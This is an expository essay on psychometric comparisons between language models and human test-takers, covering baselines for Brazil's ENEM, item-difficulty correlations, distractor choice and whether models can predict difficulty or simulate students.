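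A random sample of educated adults could be small. With 1,000 people, the estimated share who answer each item correctly has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. For a claim about educated adults, that is better evidence than the answers of three million people who chose to sit an exam. The proposal to use such a sample does not specify which country or countries it should represent, and requiring schooling excludes many of the world's adults. Researchers would also have to persuade people to take a long test seriously when the result does not affect their future.

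An ENEM baseline from educated adults would probably be lower than the exam cohort's in Mathematics, which adults have had time to forget, and might be higher in reading. It would be better for judging whether a model knows more school science than most educated Brazilians.

For a question about the exam itself, the right baseline is the candidates who sat it. If a university wants to know how many places a candidate could gain by secretly using a model, the relevant comparison is with the people who competed for places that year. These candidates are the whole group of interest, so sampling bias doesn't arise. They also sat the real paper under the real rules, so their performance doesn't have to be estimated.

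The researcher may have to leave some candidates out of the baseline. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidates sat the exam only for practice, and that a model outscored 700 people, 180 of them from the practice group. The model would be at the 70th percentile of all candidates, but it would have outscored only 520 of the 800 who could use their marks to apply, or 65%.

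## Do models and people miss the same questions in the same way?

Whichever candidates form the baseline, a percentage of correct answers depends on how many items a respondent misses but not on which ones. Suppose that two respondents answer the same six items (the numbers are invented):

| Item | Facility in the cohort | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Right | Wrong |
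| 2 | 0.80 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.70 | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.50 | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | 0.40 | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | 0.30 | Wrong | Right |

Respondents A and B both score 50% on six items. A misses the three that candidates find hardest, as an ordinary candidate might, while B misses the three easiest. With right answers scored 1 and wrong answers 0, the correlation between a respondent's item scores and facility, the proportion of candidates who answer each item correctly, is 0.93 for A and −0.93 for B. Researchers use such correlations to test whether models and people find the same items hard. They also check whether models choose the wrong options that people tend to choose.

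The first test needs a sensible yardstick, because a single person's results also correlate only weakly with the cohort's. Suppose that a candidate's chance of answering each item correctly equals its facility. The expected correlation is then about

r ≈ (standard deviation of the facilities) / √[p(1 − p)]

where *p* is the average facility. With an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15, this gives 0.31. A model whose right and wrong answers correlate at 0.3 with facility would therefore be no less typical than many of the candidates. Results averaged over many respondents should correlate much more strongly, because individual luck cancels out.

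*Psychometric Alignment* (2024) proposed a test that compares people and language models as groups. The researcher fits one item response theory (IRT) model to people's answers and another to the answers of a set of language models, then correlates the two lists of item difficulties. In simulations with 50 items and 200 people per group, the correlation was about 0.95 when the items worked identically for both groups, even if one group was much weaker. It fell to 0.81 when ten items had different difficulties for the two groups.

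The same paper shows why matching scores are not enough. It took the answers of pupils, mostly aged 11 and 12, to mathematics questions on the teaching platform Eedi, and randomly shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every pupil kept the same total, so the distribution of scores did not change. But the question difficulties in the shuffled data had a correlation of only 0.07 with the original ones.

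### Do models find the same items hard?

For each of their 18 open-weight models, Säuberli and colleagues correlated the probability of the correct answer with item facility. Probabilities carry more information than right or wrong scores, since a model can assign 95% to one correct answer and 60% to another. The correlations were highest, from 0.32 to 0.56 across models, on the Cambridge reading items at level B1, the lowest of the four levels in the data. On the NAEP items, most of the significant correlations were in reading and in grade 8 history, and the results varied a good deal by grade.

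They also used NAEP's item parameters to calculate how likely an average pupil was to answer each item correctly. Real pupils' results correlated almost perfectly with these predictions, so they were a sound basis for comparison, but the models' correlations with them were low. On some grade 4 history items the correlations were significantly negative, meaning the models tended to be more confident on items that pupils found harder. A few significant results would be expected by chance with so many models and groups of items, but the models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

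Säuberli and colleagues suggest that models may be more like people at understanding a text than at recalling facts. Another possible explanation they give is that history and economics items more often contained images, which the models received as written descriptions. The data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

A larger comparison comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, who treated 21 language models as test takers. They estimated each item's difficulty for the models from the models' right and wrong answers, and compared it with the item's difficulty for people. The items came from the US medical licensing exam, the Cambridge reading tests and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The last column below follows from their published figures:

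| Test | Correlation of difficulties | Hardest third for people: share solved by 90% of models | Other items: share solved by 90% of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 78% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 22% | 42% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 56% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 66% |

(The SAT items are labelled only easy, medium or hard, so "hardest third" is approximate there.)

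Li and colleagues emphasise the third column, which shows that nearly all the models could solve 70% of the medical items that students found hardest. They call this pattern the curse of knowledge. But that figure mostly reflects how good the models are at the medical exam as a whole. Comparing it with the last column is more informative. On three of the four tests, the items that were hard for people were clearly harder for models too. On the medical exam the difference was small, perhaps because an obscure fact is hard for a student to remember but appears often enough in the training data for a model to learn it.

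The models also rarely behaved like respondent B. On each test, at most 1.3% of the items that people found easiest were missed by more than half of the models. The school chemistry test in the chatbot study had two such items among its 22, but they seem to be uncommon on these four tests.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used far more models, about 4,350 to 5,870 for each of six benchmarks. They found mostly weak correlations between how hard questions were for the models and human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and expert ratings. This is weaker evidence about exam candidates, because a label like "grade 8" is based on where a question belongs in the curriculum, not on how many pupils can answer it.

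### Do they choose the same wrong answers?

To compare whole answer distributions, including the distractors, Säuberli and colleagues used KL divergence, the same measure with which they fitted the temperatures. With people's shares as the first distribution and the model's probabilities as the second, it is large when many people chose an option to which the model gave little probability. Suppose that 50% of people choose the key of a four-option item, and 30%, 15% and 5% choose the three distractors. Here are the divergences for five invented models:

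| Model's answers | Key | First distractor | Second | Third | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors in people's order | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| All distractors alike | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.14 |
| All options alike | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Distractors in reverse order | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Nearly certain of the key | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.70 |

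The fourth model gives the key exactly the right probability but matches people's answers less closely than uniform guessing would, because it favours the wrong distractor. The last model would get the item right but has by far the largest divergence, which is why Säuberli and colleagues compared the distributions after temperature scaling.

The main baseline works like the second row. It has the answer key, gives the correct option the same probability on every item, and splits the remaining probability equally among the distractors. Larger models came closer to the human distributions than smaller ones. However, only a few very large models did significantly better than this baseline, and only on the B1 items.

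Säuberli and colleagues conclude that the models are bad at predicting which wrong options will tempt people. That is probably right, but KL divergence cannot separate this weakness from others. A model can also score worse than the baseline because it gets some items wrong, while the baseline is given the correct answers, or because it is confident on the wrong items. A cleaner test would compare only the wrong options.

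Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, ran such a test on the Cambridge items. They gave each of 42 models four prompts, one plain and three that asked it to act as a weak, average or good student, and pooled the answers. On 53.9% of the items, the models' most common wrong answer was also people's most common wrong answer. Choosing a wrong answer at random would match on 34.9%, slightly more than one in three because wrong answers sometimes tied for most common among people. The models therefore share some, but not all, of people's common mistakes.

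Some wrong options attract mainly weak students, while others also attract strong ones. When Chen and colleagues compared people and models on this measure, agreement nearly disappeared, with a correlation of only 0.09. The models' mistakes give some idea of which wrong options look plausible, but very little idea of which students will choose them.

The 53.9% is also weak evidence about the best models, because the weaker ones made most of the mistakes. Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, got about 59% of the items wrong, and GPT-5.5 got 4% wrong.

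### Why near-perfect scores leave little to compare

A model with a 4% error rate on the 793 Cambridge items makes about 30 mistakes. If it picked among the wrong answers at random, about a third of its mistakes would match the wrong answer people choose most often, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. The share that match would have to exceed about 50% before a researcher could rule out chance.

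The problem is worse on a single exam section. If a model misses exactly one of *n* items, the correlation between its results and facility is

r = z / √(n − 1)

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the missed item's facility falls below the average. On a section of 45 items, the correlation is 0.30 if the missed item is two standard deviations harder than average, zero if it is of average difficulty, and −0.30 if it is two standard deviations easier. One mistake decides the whole result, and even a mistake on a very hard item produces only a modest correlation. If the model makes no mistakes, the correlation is undefined.

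A correlation near zero is therefore poor evidence that the questions that are hard for a very strong model differ from those that are hard for people. The same problem affects the correlations between whole exams in Vietnam.

The probabilities a model assigns to each answer letter would help, because they vary even among questions it answers correctly, but several developers no longer provide them for their strongest models. Harder items would produce more mistakes, but if an item is hard enough to defeat the best models, most candidates may be guessing, and the share answering each such item correctly would then cluster near the guessing rate.

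### Can models predict which items people will miss?

A model that answers every item correctly may still predict which ones students will find hard, as a good teacher can. Predicting difficulty is a separate task from answering the item, and researchers usually give the model the correct answer before asking it to rate the difficulty.

Li and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.28 between the models' ratings and the real difficulties. The averages for the four tests ranged from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 had the highest overall correlation, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. If the ratings and the real difficulties both follow a bell-shaped distribution, a model with a correlation of 0.28 would pick the harder of two random items about 59% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.44 about 65% of the time, compared with 50%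 by chance.

The models also tended to rate items as too easy, and their ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results. Averaging several models' ratings can therefore remove only some of the error. On SAT mathematics, combining the best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker models then lowered it.

Brazil's exam gives similar results. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM items from 2017 to 2022 on a scale of 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with Inep's difficulty parameters. With the best prompt for each model, the rank correlations ranged from 0.10 for a small Llama model to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These correlations are slightly inflated because Brant and colleagues chose the best prompts using the same items. On the other hand, the models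 read English translations with descriptions in place of images, which may have removed some of what made the items hard.

All ten models underestimated how difficult the items were, OpenAI's o3 by about three points. Ratings can have a low error without separating easy items from hard ones. Giving every item the average difficulty produced a typical error of 1.19 points, smaller than any model's. The small Llama model had the lowest error of the ten (1.40) and was the worst at ranking items by difficulty, because its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale.

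The ENEM study also found that Mathematics items with images were easier for candidates than those without, while the models rated the two kinds about equally hard. If the Mathematics items that *Alvorada-Bench* left out were also easier for candidates than the ones it kept, its borrowed human score understates the models' lead.

Predicting an item's discrimination, or how well it separates strong students from weak ones, was harder still. Chen and colleagues asked their 42 models to do this for each Cambridge item. Among items at the same language level, the median correlation with the true values was 0.01, and the best of 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.17. Treating the models as students and calculating discrimination from their answers worked better, with a correlation of 0.23, but that is still far too low to replace a trial with real students.

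Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's difficulty ratings predicted its own mistakes. When they compared an item a model got wrong with one it got right, the model had rated the first as harder only 56% of the time on average, and 67% for GPT-5. They interpret this as evidence that the models lack insight into their own limits. But the models were rating difficulty for students, so a model that correctly judged students' weaknesses to be different from its own would also get a low figure. A fairer test would be to ask the model how likely it is to be wrong.

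### Can models imitate students?

The third task is to answer as a student would, mistakes included. Test designers would like models to do this because trying out new questions on real students is slow and expensive.

Telling a model to answer as a weak student has little effect on its accuracy. In Li and colleagues' study, the change was usually less than one percentage point. GPT-5 went from 95.8% to 95.7% on the Cambridge items, and GPT-4.1 improved from 88.8% to 91.5% on SAT reading and writing. Chen and colleagues found that only 8 of 42 models scored lowest as a weak student, higher as an average one and highest as a good one. The average gap between the weak and good student roles was 0.56 points.

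These prompts were short and did not describe what a weak student gets wrong. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, tested more detailed prompts on 489 NAEP items. They asked 11 models to answer as an average pupil in grade 4, 8 or 12, and estimated where each model would rank among real pupils. A perfect imitation would rank at the 50th percentile. On grade 4 reading, Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th, while o3-mini stayed at the 99th or above. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across both subjects and all three grades.

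Even a model at exactly the 50th percentile would have matched only the average pupil's ability estimate, and like respondent B, it could still miss different items. The most detailed prompt instructed the model to first consider whether an average pupil would answer the item correctly and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer. A model can follow that instruction well only if it can predict how difficult pupils will find an item, which most models do poorly.

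The most encouraging results come from *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used ten open-weight models and 631 NAEP mathematics items. For each item, a model answered as 300 imaginary pupils at four skill levels, using a description of what pupils at each level can do. The share of correct answers in this simulated class was used to predict the item's real facility. Combining three of Google's Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. By the same conversion as before, a correlation of 0.82 means correctly picking the harder of two items about 81% of the time.

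Acquaye and colleagues chose those three models for their good results, but the average of all ten still reached a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74. When they asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly, the correlations were close to zero. So the models and pupils do agree about difficulty on these items, but asking the models directly did not reveal it.

It is less clear that the role-play produced this result. The Gemma models in the combination could solve only 72% to 83% of the items by themselves. Even without a role, a model will answer some items correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, so its success rate over 300 answers may follow facility simply because it makes more errors on the mathematics that pupils also find hard. The simulated pupils with more skill did score higher, so the roles had some effect. Sampling the same models 300 times without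 a role would show how much the roles added. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that the useful information comes mainly from differences between models. Answers from different models without any role had a correlation of 0.21 with the items' discrimination, but answers from one model playing different students had a correlation of about zero.

This would help explain why weaker models are often better at simulating students. *Psychometric Alignment* reported that smaller models tended to match people's item difficulties better than larger ones. Giving models different personas improved the match, but it stayed far below the agreement between two groups of people. But lower accuracy doesn't guarantee a closer match. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B solved 81% of the items and reached correlations of only 0.42 to 0.44, while Gemma-3-27b solved 83% and stayed above 0.70.

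The simulated classes were much worse at making the same mistakes as pupils. Their most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on about 31% to 47% of items, depending on the model. Acquaye and colleagues describe this as modestly above chance, which they put at 25% for items with four options and 20% for those with five. But both answers being compared are wrong, so picking randomly among the wrong options would produce a match about 33% of the time with four options and 25% with five. The worst simulated classes may therefore have predicted pupils' most common mistake no better than chance, and even the best missed it on more than half of the items.
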